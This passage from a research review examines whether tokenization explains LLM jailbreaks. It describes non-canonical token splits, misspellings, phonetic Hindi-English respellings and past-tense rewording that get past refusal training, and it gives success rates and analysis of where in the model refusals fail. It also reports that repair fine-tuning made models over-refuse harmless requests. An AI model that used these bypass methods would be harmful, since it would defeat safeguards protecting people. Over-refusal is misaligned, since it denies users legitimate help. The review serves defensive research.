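where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction becomes 0.75 and 0.5, which gives a score of 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is entirely vague and unconvincing.

Souly and colleagues checked the method against people's ratings of 1,361 answers, mostly to requests disguised by one of 17 jailbreaks. The method's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated at 0.85 with the human ranking, or 0.90 for a version that uses a small fine-tuned model. The older method of searching answers for refusal phrases correlated at −0.39, so it tended to reverse the human ranking. They also found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

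#### Compliance as distance grows

Geh and colleagues then took one harmful request, for malware to attack a financial institution, and sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one. They generated 32 answers to each. The canonical tokenization tended to score lowest. Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell, while OLMo 2's kept rising. They think that moving away from the canonical tokenization weakens the refusal but also gradually destroys the request's meaning, and that the meaning was better preserved in OLMo 2. Randomly sampled tokenizations were enough to produce harmful answers, but the test used only one request, so it can't show how common the effect is.

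The main experiment used three collections of harmful requests. This time, an automated search chose how to split each request into tokens, looking for splits that made the model more likely to begin its response cooperatively. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score with the canonical tokenization, then with the chosen one.

| Model | AdvBench (520 requests) | Malicious (100 requests) | Masterkey (45 requests) |
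|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | .023 → .275 | .176 → .517 | .272 → .451 |
| Gemma 2 | .020 → .150 | .042 → .104 | .219 → .290 |
| OLMo 2 | .015 → .214 | .036 → .238 | .231 → .370 |

All nine scores rose, and Llama 3's score on AdvBench rose twelvefold, though the wording of the requests stayed the same. Because these scores are averages, .275 could mean a few very useful answers or many slightly useful ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also rated the answers, which helps distinguish the two cases. It gave its highest harmfulness rating to 1.1% of Llama 3's answers on AdvBench with canonical tokens and to 23.7% with the chosen ones. That share rose from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2. So most attempts still failed to get a fully harmful answer, even from these small models. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues point out that 24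 of its 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb.

Geh and colleagues compared the method with three established jailbreaks that add text to the request. On Llama 3 it beat all three. On Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 at least one of the others did better on AdvBench, with scores of .429 and .447. Combining methods sometimes helped a lot. AutoDAN, which places machine-generated text around the request, scored .239 on OLMo 2 alone and .670 when the request inside it was split into tokens in an unusual way.

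On Llama 3, the same combination scored .099, compared with .275 for unusual cuts alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks. If so, the familiar wording around the request brought the refusals back, even though the request was still in unfamiliar tokens. That fits the idea of triggers, but it also suggests that training can cover an attack once developers know about it.

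### Altered spelling in five model families

A misspelled word usually breaks into more and smaller tokens, as *lower* did when two of its letters changed places. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) argue that this fragmentation explains why small spelling changes get past safety training while people can still read the request. They tested Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with four to eight billion parameters. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used an automated procedure to alter the spelling and fragment the words most relevant to safety.

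Their main measure concerns the first token of the answer, since a model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define the margin of safety for a prompt as

gap = highest logit of any refusing token − highest logit of any agreeing token

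A positive gap means that the top refusing word is more likely than the top agreeing word to be the first token of the response. Altered spelling turned the gap from positive to negative on 80–100% of the requests that the models had refused.

A flipped trigger doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, because the model may begin by agreeing and then refuse, or it may misunderstand the request. Only 48% of the flips led to harmful output, ranging from 29% to 65% across the five models. Together, the two results mean that roughly 38% to 48% of the requests the models had refused produced a harmful answer after the spelling change. Li and colleagues checked their ratings with three judges and found the order of the results stable, but the absolute levels could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction.

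The gap also predicted behaviour better for some models than for others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.84 over all models, but scores for individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. For at least one model, the first token was a rather poor predictor of what followed.

Li and colleagues then looked for where in the model the refusal fails. They used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another and checking whether the behaviour changes. They traced the disruption to about the last 30% of the layers. When they altered only selected words, they found that the safety-relevant ones were responsible, so the effect isn't just a general reaction to messy text.

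They also searched for deliberately fragmented prompts in three public safety-training datasets and found none among 30,000 examples. To test the search, they ran it on prompts they had fragmented themselves, to the degree the attack requires, and it caught at least 99% of them. This data would therefore give a model no examples of refusing a fragmented request, but developers of commercial models may use other data.

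These results are limited as evidence against the tokenizer, because a misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens, and a test of misspelled words can't by itself show which change matters. Geh and colleagues kept the letters the same and changed only the tokens, and found that this alone can weaken refusals. But tokens may not account for the whole effect of a misspelling, because a byte-level model would also receive an unfamiliar sequence when a word is misspelled.

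### Phonetic spelling and the inside of Llama 3

People who text in a second language often spell words by sound, for example "dezain" for "design". Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, used such spellings to test whether informal writing gets past safety training. They turned each of 460 harmful questions into a hypothetical scenario, replaced some of the English with Hindi in Latin letters, as many Indians do online, and then respelled the sensitive words by sound. They worked largely by hand and needed no access to a model's internals.

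The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer after each step, without any further jailbreak. The last column shows how many of the non-refusing answers to the fully altered prompts were relevant to the original request, as a share.

| Model | English scenario | With Hindi | With Hindi and phonetic spelling | Relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
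| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

Only the change from the third column to the fourth measures the effect of spelling. The spelling raised the rate of harmful answers by 26 points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Llama 3, but slightly lowered it for the other two models. Mistral already answered most of the English prompts, so there were few refusals left to remove. Mixing in Hindi accounts for about half of Llama 3's total increase. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 also interpreted the spelling better than the other two models did.

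Familiar jailbreak wording again made the attack less effective. When Aswal and Jaiswal wrapped the respelled prompts in a well-known kind of role-play instructions, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 50% to between 0% and 18%, and Llama 3's fell from 63% to between 0% and 21%.

#### Which tokens contribute to a refusal

Aswal and Jaiswal then examined Llama 3 with an attribution method, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a given output, in this case a typical refusal. They looked at the embeddings and at layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 32. In an English prompt about hate speech, the sensitive words contributed strongly to the refusal up to layer 8, and two of them up to layer 16. The pattern was similar in the version with Hindi, which kept these words in English. After the respelling, the tokenizer split the words into harmless-looking fragments that contributed much less.

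This is the most direct illustration of a trigger disappearing, but Aswal and Jaiswal chose prompts for which respelling had already worked and the version with Hindi had mostly failed. In their example, they also replaced one of the sensitive English words with a Hindi equivalent, so fragmentation alone can't explain that word's weaker contribution.

#### What the middle layers still recognise

A second test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. At each layer, Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones, then tried it on the respelled prompts without further training. The probes were about 99% accurate on English at every layer. On the respelled prompts, their accuracy started at about 50%, no better than guessing, rose to as much as 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% in layers 24 to 32.

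By the middle layers, Llama 3 has recombined the fragments well enough for the same probe to recognise a harmful request in either spelling, so the tokenizer doesn't simply hide the harmful words from the model. The difference returns in the late layers, where Li and colleagues also found the disruption with another method. The probe's failure there shows only that those layers represent the two spellings differently, and the information may still be there in another form. Still, the result changes the case against the tokenizer, because splitting the words triggers the failure, but the model recovers from the split and then loses the connection to refusal in the later layers.

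### Attempts at repair

Li and colleagues added fragmented prompts to the safety training of 55 versions of their models, using direct preference optimization (DPO) among other methods. In the three model families where they could rule out the size of the training set as an explanation, no DPO setup reliably stopped the attack, and results changed with the random starting point of training or the set of examples. This suggests that missing examples are not the whole problem.

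The other method, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, stopped the attack in three of the five families, but only because the models began to refuse harmless prompts as well. They hadn't learned to recognise a harmful request in fragments. Li and colleagues propose a paired test called Conv-Benign to tell the two outcomes apart, since measuring attack success alone would have made the failed repair look like a success.

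They conclude that fragmented training examples are necessary but not sufficient, at least with LoRA, the training method they used. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A developer's safety training can change every parameter and use far more data, so the failure of these repairs doesn't show that a developer's would fail.

Aswal and Jaiswal had more success with another approach. They left Llama 3's layers up to the 17th unchanged and trained the later ones to treat a respelled prompt like its English version. The training error had two parts:

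*L* = average of [1 − cos(*h*(English), *h*(respelled))] + *τ*² · KL(*p*(English) ‖ *p*(respelled))

The first part compares the internal values *h* of the two versions at each trained layer, and is zero when they point in the same direction. The second compares their next-token probabilities *p*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and *τ*, set to 2 here, smooths them. The model only had to copy its own behaviour on the English prompts, so the examples contained no new refusals.

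On a separate set of automatically respelled prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 46% to 22%. Aswal and Jaiswal report two measures for this test, but neither would reveal the problem that Li and colleagues ran into, because one counts harmful answers and the other excludes refusals. The drop still shows that training can restore some of the lost refusals without changing the tokenizer. This counts against the view that the tokenizer is the root cause and leaves room for mismatched generalization as the explanation.

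### What an attacker has to control

The experiments with unchanged text and those with altered spelling assume very different attackers.

| | Choosing the tokenization | Altering the spelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The token numbers that reach the model | The text |
| Where it works | Open-weight models, or a service that accepts token numbers | Any text box |
| What tokenizing the input again does | Removes the unusual cuts | Nothing, because the cuts are already canonical |

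Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has limited use against closed models. The search needs access to token numbers and to the model's probabilities for possible answers, and many companies don't reveal those probabilities. They also note that tokenizing the input again can lose information, since different token numbers sometimes stand for the same text, as 8,381 pairs do in Gemma 2. But that loss affects legitimate users of token numbers, and tokenizing again still removes the attacker's cuts.

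People who run an open-weight model can remove its safety training entirely with further fine-tuning, so unusual ways of cutting text into tokens add little to what they can already do. Souly and colleagues used one such fine-tuned model, Dolphin, as a ready source of harmful answers. An application that passes on token numbers from an outside source is a more plausible victim. Geh and colleagues simulated this by attaching a malicious instruction to other people's harmless requests, in 440 combinations, and the models followed the instruction more often when it was cut in unusual ways.

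Altered spelling has none of these restrictions. An attacker may need an open model to find the most effective changes, but can type the resulting text anywhere, and the spellings that Aswal and Jaiswal wrote by hand worked on a commercial model. The evidence against the tokenizer is therefore clearest for the attack that matters least in practice. Altered spelling is the greater threat, but its effect is harder to attribute to the tokenizer because the text changes too.

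### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these results come from open models with one to eight billion parameters, many released in 2024 or earlier. They show that a model can lose much of its tendency to refuse while still understanding the request, and that this happens in several model families with different tokenizers and developers. We can't infer from them how often it would happen in the strongest current models, which are much larger and have had more extensive safety training. Commercial services also usually add separate filters.

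Aswal and Jaiswal tested image generators that are closer to current products. With Nano Banana Pro, an image model that Google based on Gemini 3 Pro, both Hindi and phonetic spelling increased the number of harmful images. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused the altered prompts far less often, but Google's moderation filter then blocked many of the images, so a weakness in the model doesn't necessarily carry over to the whole service.

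*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two much stronger models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers, encodings and requests split into parts, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Attacks that an automated system kept rewriting in response to the model's answers still sometimes succeeded. Fixed disguises, like altered spelling, make a request look unfamiliar, so their failure suggests that better safety training can cover many unfamiliar forms. But they differ from the spellings Li and colleagues used, which a search had tuned to break up particular words.

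Greater ability could make a model either safer or less safe. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models generally cope better with unusual tokenizations, which the models seem to treat as misspelled text. A model that understands the text despite the misspellings is more likely to recognise that it should refuse, but if it doesn't refuse, it can also give a more useful answer. In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, phonetic spelling weakened refusals most in the models that understood it best.

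## The case that gaps in safety training are the cause

A language model learns from far more kinds of text in pretraining than in safety training. The rival explanation is that this difference causes the failures, and that an unusual token sequence is only one of many ways a request can fall outside the safety data.

### The origin of the idea

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why people kept finding jailbreaks for ChatGPT and similar systems, even though developers had trained the models against earlier ones. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these objectives in conflict.

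They called the other cause mismatched generalization. It occurs when an input lies outside the safety training data but within the range of what the model learned to handle in pretraining. The second condition matters because an attacker gains nothing from a request the model can't understand. Their main example was Base64. Large models had evidently learned the encoding in pretraining, while the safety data probably contained no requests written in it. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the training data of commercial models, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

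Many of their other examples use ordinary words, which the tokenizer splits as usual. For instance, an attacker can place a request among many unrelated ones or ask for the answer as an encyclopedia article. Wei and colleagues tried such methods on 32 harmful prompts and judged the answers by hand. The table shows how often two leading models of the time gave an answer on the harmful topic.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
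|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Letters replaced by similar-looking numbers | 9% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 6% |
| Placed among unrelated requests | 44% | 47% |
| As a Wikipedia article | 38% | 0% |

The two altered spellings would produce unusual tokens and the unrelated requests wouldn't, yet the spellings did worse at getting past safety training. The models had little trouble reading the altered spellings, since at most 6% of the answers were unclear and nearly all the rest were refusals. The sample is small, and these spellings followed a fixed rule, whereas later attacks search for the most effective change. Still, the results show that a request can get past safety training more easily in normal tokens than in broken ones.

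Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. A more capable model understands more forms of input, so its safety training has more to cover. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand Base64, while GPT-4 could follow instructions written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

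### A failure with ordinary words

Changing the tense of a harmful request can be enough to get past refusal training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, and counted a request as a success if any of up to 20 attempts worked. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o, a single attempt worked for 57% of the requests. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the result matters here because past-tense questions consist of common words in their usual tokens.

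Missing data is less clearly the cause. Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would be a gap in coverage. They also suggest that the models may have treated questions about the past as harmless historical interest, which would be an error of judgement.

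Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that refusals tend to carry over to other languages, but didn't carry over to the past tense. This counts against the view that the tokenizer is to blame, because translation changes nearly every token, while a change of tense changes only a few. (Refusals don't carry over completely between languages, as the effect of mixing in Hindi showed.) On the other hand, the past-tense attack worked less well for topics such as harassment, and they think this is because those requests contain more telltale words. This fits the evidence that refusals depend on particular words.

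### How models read tokens they never saw in training

Mismatched generalization requires a model to understand unusual tokenizations without having trained on them. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks, this ability varied widely between models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four answer choices per question, the three instruction-tuned models they tested scored as follows.

| Model | Normal tokens | Random smaller tokens | Single characters |
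|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

Splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's score by 7.3 percentage points, Llama's by 24.0 and OLMo's by 29.1. OLMo then scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The models did better when they could write out an answer instead of only picking an option. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because a model writes its answer in normal tokens, which it can then build on.

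Splitting text in an unusual way can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 identified what a piece of code does in 82.9% of cases when it received the text as single characters, compared with 68.6% with its usual tokens. Its tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do in large numbers, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

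#### Where the ability comes from

To find out when models acquire this ability, Zheng and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, from successive stages of training. They gave each version instructions cut into single characters. The base models, which had only been pretrained, wrote garbled text full of odd spellings and repetitions. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers.

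The base models had nevertheless interpreted much of the input correctly. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to repeat words split into unusual tokens, the base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. Neither could reliably distinguish an unusual split of a correctly spelled word from a real misspelling. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned one 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

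Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and instruction-tuned models both treat text split into unusual tokens as if it were full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it imitates the mistakes and soon produces nonsense. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in fluent language no matter how the instruction looks.

They tested this by fine-tuning a small Llama base model in several ways. Common English words made up 79% of the words in its replies when the training data had the usual markers between instruction and answer, 7% when it had no markers, and 18% when the markers separated two halves of a single text. The model therefore needs to learn that the answer is a separate turn in a conversation, with its own style.

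#### Why refusal might carry over less well than answering

Geh and colleagues attribute the success of their attack to how models are trained. They argue that pretraining uses enough data for a model to understand a text in many of its tokenizations, while safety training uses too little for the model's refusals to carry over to them.

But the amount and variety of data can't be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning also uses relatively little data, all of it in normal tokens, yet the ability to answer carries over to unusual tokens. Wei and colleagues noticed that instruction-following also carried over to encoded requests better than refusal did. The explanation therefore also needs a reason why refusals are more fragile. One possibility, which none of these studies tests, is that the model answers by default once it recognises a request, and a refusal has to override that default.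 Anything that weakens the signal for refusal would then cause the model to answer.

### Training on varied tokenizations

If missing examples are the problem, a developer could train the model on many tokenizations of the same text. One way to produce them is BPE-dropout, a 2020 method that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. With the small vocabulary from the first section, *lower* normally becomes [low, er·]. If the tokenizer skips the merge of "lo" and "w", the result is [lo, w, er·], and if it skips the merge of "e" and "r·", the result is [low, e, r·].

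*StochasTok* (2025) describes a method that works with any tokenizer, because it only changes the finished token sequence. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same text, and repeats this a set number of times:

number of splits = *α* × number of tokens in the canonical sequence

For [low, er·] and *α* = 0.5, this means one split, which gives either [lo, w, er·] or [low, e, r·]. A developer can apply the method during pretraining or add it to an already pretrained model.

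Steger and colleagues show that each method has a drawback. BPE-dropout is hard to control. When they skipped merges with a probability of 0.5, the same sentence received anywhere from 6 to 44 extra splits. StochasTok can't produce every tokenization. For instance, it can't split *revolution* into [re, vol, ution], because it would first have to make a token "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore designed a third method, Uniform-K, which is equally likely to pick any tokenization at a chosen distance from the canonical one.

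#### Random and adversarial cuts

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles, such as which of four words contains a certain letter most often. They then tested it on questions with normal and randomly chosen tokenizations. The 29.8% loss mentioned in the first section comes from this test and is in percentage points.

| Tokenization during fine-tuning | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with random tokenizations |
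|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, *α* = 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok, *α* = 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K, *α* = 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Uniform-K, *α* = 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

With enough variety in fine-tuning, the loss almost disappeared, and accuracy with normal tokens didn't suffer. The model also took no longer to run.

Random cuts are a mild test, since an attacker would look for the most damaging one. Steger and colleagues adapted Geh and colleagues' search so that it looked for tokenizations with the largest margin of error:

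margin = score of the best wrong answer − score of the right answer

These cuts lowered the normally fine-tuned model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, far below guessing. The model fine-tuned with Uniform-K scored 69.6% against them. Varied training recovered most of the lost accuracy but left a gap of about 25 points that a determined attacker could still use.

#### Which stage of training matters

In a separate experiment, Steger and colleagues trained a model with only 50 million parameters from scratch so they could vary both stages of training. They tested it on spelling tasks such as inserting or deleting a letter. The table shows its accuracy on adversarial tokenizations, with the strongest settings they report for each stage.

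| | Normal fine-tuning | Varied fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pretraining | 7% | 43% |
| Varied pretraining | 21% | 71% |

Varied pretraining helped only a little when normal fine-tuning followed it. This result follows from the coverage account, under which a narrow last stage leaves the model vulnerable even if the first stage was broad. However, the model was tiny, and the larger models in the study all had normal pretraining.

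Varied pretraining also made the small model worse at predicting normal text, raising its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) from 29.8 to 53.1. This happened partly because the model had also learned to predict unusual tokens. Steger and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can avoid this by varying only the tokens of the question and keeping the answer in normal ones.

Varied fine-tuning brought the Llama model's internal vectors for different cuts of the same word closer together, especially in the later layers, whereas normal fine-tuning left them as far apart as before. Two studies in the previous section also located the loss of refusals in the later layers, so varied fine-tuning may act on the part of the model where refusals are lost.

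Some of the weakness disappeared without any training. Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model five solved puzzles before each question. The model answered 18.8% of adversarially cut questions correctly when the puzzles were in normal tokens, and about 50% when the puzzles also had unusual cuts. It could evidently already read much of the text and needed only a few examples of how to treat it.

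Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an attack can change the output of a simplified one-layer model. The limit grows with the size of the model's weights and with the square root of the number of tokens the attacker changes. The experiments are better evidence, because the proof doesn't show that varied training lowers the limit. The proof also treats each change as the replacement of one token by another, though splitting a token makes the sequence longer.

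All of these tests measure accuracy, such as whether a model can still solve a puzzle or recall a fact, and none measures whether it refuses a harmful request. If a model got better at reading but not at refusing, that could even help an attacker. At least one large model, DeepSeek-V3, has already been trained with random splitting, applied to some tokens made up of several punctuation marks. But its developers wanted to help the model with prompts that end in the middle of a token, and Zheng and colleagues note that the developers published no test of the splitting's effect.

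### What the coverage account predicts

If gaps in safety training are the cause, adding the missing forms of input to the safety data should fix the failures without changing the tokenizer. A byte-level model with equally narrow safety data should also fail when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form.

Even on this account, a byte-level model would be immune to attacks that change only the tokenization. The second prediction is that switching to bytes would not by itself stop attacks that change the text, such as misspellings, rewordings and codes. A misspelled word is an unfamiliar sequence in bytes as well as in tokens, and a question reworded into the past tense is still in the past tense when the model reads it as bytes.

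This prediction is an inference from how the models work. No published study appears to have measured refusals in a byte-level model with safety training. Someone who blames the tokenizer can reply that the unfamiliar sequence would be closer to the familiar one in a byte-level model. Swapping two letters of *lower* changes only two bytes, but in the small vocabulary it replaces the single token "er·" with three others. Refusals might therefore carry over more easily in a byte-level model, even with the same safety data.

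Results from recent models give the first prediction some support. In the large test described in the previous section, fixed disguises almost never worked on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which still use tokenizers as far as is known. But the test didn't show which part of their training was responsible.

### Can the failed repairs be explained?

The most direct evidence against the first prediction comes from Li and colleagues, who added fragmented prompts to safety training. This either gave unreliable results or made the models refuse harmless requests as well.

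Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar trade-off in a case where the tokenizer had no obvious role. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless ones about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Success of past-tense attack | Harmless requests refused |
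|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Too many refusals in the data made the model overcautious, even though every word was tokenized as usual. Wei and colleagues had seen signs of the same overcaution in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. It refused every role-play attack in their tests, but also a harmless request in the same format. For each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of their other attacks still worked. Excessive refusal seems to be a general risk of training against one form of attack, and Li and colleagues' results don't show that the tokenizer causes it.

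The comparison also supports the view that the tokenizer is part of the problem. A few hundred examples were enough to stop the past-tense attack, and a 2% share of refusals in the training data made it much less effective with few side effects. Li and colleagues found no setting that worked as reliably for fragmented words. One explanation is that a change of tense follows one regular pattern, while a word can be split in many ways. That would mean the tokenizer makes the gap in safety training harder to close, even if it didn't create it.

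Those who blame the training can answer that Steger and colleagues' model learned to handle random token splits from only a sample of them. The model was trained with LoRA, as the failed repairs were, so this limited form of training can evidently teach a model to read unusual tokens. That weakens the argument that the repairs failed because they used LoRA. But the model was trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle, and the spelling never changed. Learning to refuse harmful misspelled requests, while still answering harmless ones with similar misspellings, may be considerably harder.

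The type of training may matter as much as the examples. Aswal and Jaiswal's more successful repair taught the model to treat a respelled prompt as it already treated the English one. This gives the model no general reason to refuse odd-looking text, because a harmless prompt would still get the same answer when respelled. They still call tokenization the root cause, but they also attribute the problem to a gap between the informal spelling in pretraining data and the standard spelling in safety data.

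A direct test would be to give a token-based model and a byte-level model the same safety training, then compare how often each refuses misspelled harmful requests and misspelled harmless ones. If both models failed equally, that would suggest the training data is the cause, whereas a clear advantage for the byte-level model would suggest it is the tokenizer. Olmo 3 and Bolmo, the byte-level model converted from it, are an imperfect pair for this test. Bolmo still uses Olmo 3's token embeddings and closely follows its token boundaries, so its failures could also come from either of these.

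## The case that byte-level models keep a tokenizer inside

If a byte-level model still has to divide text into units, switching to bytes may only move the weak point to another part of the model. The title of Catherine Arnett's essay *There is no such thing as a tokenizer-free lunch* (2025) sums up this third view. Minixhofer and colleagues, who built Bolmo, also consider "tokenizer-free" the wrong label. They argue that every byte-level model has a tokenizer, the encoding that turns characters into bytes, and that many have a second one inside that groups the bytes into patches.

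### UTF-8 as a tokenizer

Minixhofer and colleagues use "tokenization" for any division of an input, including sound and images, into discrete symbols. By this definition, a model that reads bytes also needs a tokenizer, and they write that "it is more correct to say that UTF-8 is the tokenizer". This tokenizer's vocabulary is the 256 possible byte values.

UTF-8 is one of several text encodings, and the choice of encoding affects what the model receives. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the opening of the *Rigveda*, a collection of Sanskrit hymns, whose nine characters, counting vowel signs, take 27 bytes in UTF-8. They would take 18 in UTF-16, another standard encoding. Minixhofer and colleagues call UTF-8 Latin-centric and suggest trying alternatives such as SCRIPT, which Arnett helped to design.

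As a tokenizer, UTF-8 matters less for safety than the patches do. It gives an attacker very little to exploit, because the same text can't have different byte sequences. Someone with direct access to the model's input could send bytes that don't form valid text, which safety training has probably never covered. But a service can reject invalid bytes before they reach the model, much as it can remove unusual cuts by tokenizing a prompt again.

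### How much depends on the patch boundaries

BLT, H-Net and Bolmo are all "latent tokenizer" models in Minixhofer and colleagues' terms, because they divide text into patches internally. (Plain transformers that process every byte separately have no explicit patches, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to them directly.)

A test of Bolmo's design shows how much a model can depend on its patch boundaries. Minixhofer and colleagues converted a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After the first stage of the conversion, they tested it both with the old tokenizer's exact boundaries and with boundaries from its own predictor.

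| Boundary predictor | Bytes with the right boundary decision | Average score with exact boundaries | Average score with predicted boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one byte ahead | 99.2% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| Doesn't see ahead | 96.0% | 58.0% | 42.5% |

Errors on 4% of bytes lowered the average by 15.5 points. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly one error for every six tokens. The test probably overstates the problem for a finished model, because the main transformer had trained only on the old tokens and not yet on patches. Anything that disturbs the boundaries could still do considerable damage.

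### How a misspelling changes the patches

The sentence "We drank tea." from the section on architectures shows how this could happen in BLT, which places boundaries according to the entropy of the next byte. Here two letters of "drank" are swapped, and the entropies are again invented.

| Byte | W | e | _ | d | r | n | a | k | _ | t | e | a | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
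| Entropy | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Change | | −2.9 | −0.7 | +3.1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | +2.6 | −0.8 | −1.1 | +1.8 | −1.4 | −1.5 | +0.8 |

The "n" has the same entropy as the "a" it replaced, because entropy depends only on the preceding bytes. The effect starts one byte later, when the small entropy model has to predict what follows "drn" and its prediction is less certain.

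With a global threshold of 2.0, the correct sentence has four patches, [We_, d, rank_, tea.], and the misspelled one has six, [We_, d, rn, a, k_, tea.]. With a relative threshold of 1.5, the misspelling raises the number of patches from three to four, and the misspelled word becomes [drn, ak_]. So fragmentation can happen in a patch-based model too. The large transformer runs once per patch, so under the global threshold it does 50% more computation on the misspelled sentence, although both versions have 13 bytes.

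The two rules would differ even more on long strings of random characters. Entropy stays high from one byte to the next in these strings, so the global rule would make nearly every byte its own patch. The string would need about four times as many runs of the large transformer as ordinary text of the same length. Under the relative rule, the same string could be grouped into a few long patches and get very little computation, because there would be few rises in entropy.

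A BPE tokenizer splits text into word-like chunks and tokenizes each chunk separately, so earlier sentences don't affect how it divides a word. BLT's patches do depend on earlier text, especially when that text is repetitive. Someone who can only type text could therefore change how BLT groups the letters of a harmful word without misspelling it. Doing the same to a token-based model requires direct access to the token IDs.

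We can only infer how this would affect refusals. An attacker might look for contexts in which the patches of a harmful request no longer trigger a refusal, or raise a provider's costs by sending text that forces many short patches. Token-based models have a similar cost problem, since rare characters can take one token per byte. But the dependence on context could also make a patch-based model more robust, because it already encounters many ways of dividing the same word in ordinary training. This resembles the varied tokenizations that made Steger and colleagues' models more accurate on text split in unusual ways.

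#### Boundaries that follow spaces

Some evidence on disturbed boundaries comes from accuracy tests. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted Llama and Qwen models into byte-level ones with learned boundaries like H-Net's. They found that the model consistently ended a patch at the last character before a space. When every letter had a space after it, each letter became its own patch. When spaces were missing, the model could not find the words.

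The effect on accuracy varied by model. When the text had spaces between all letters, the fully converted Llama model answered 48.6% of HellaSwag questions correctly, slightly more than the original's 46.6%. The converted Qwen model answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 59.9% for the original.

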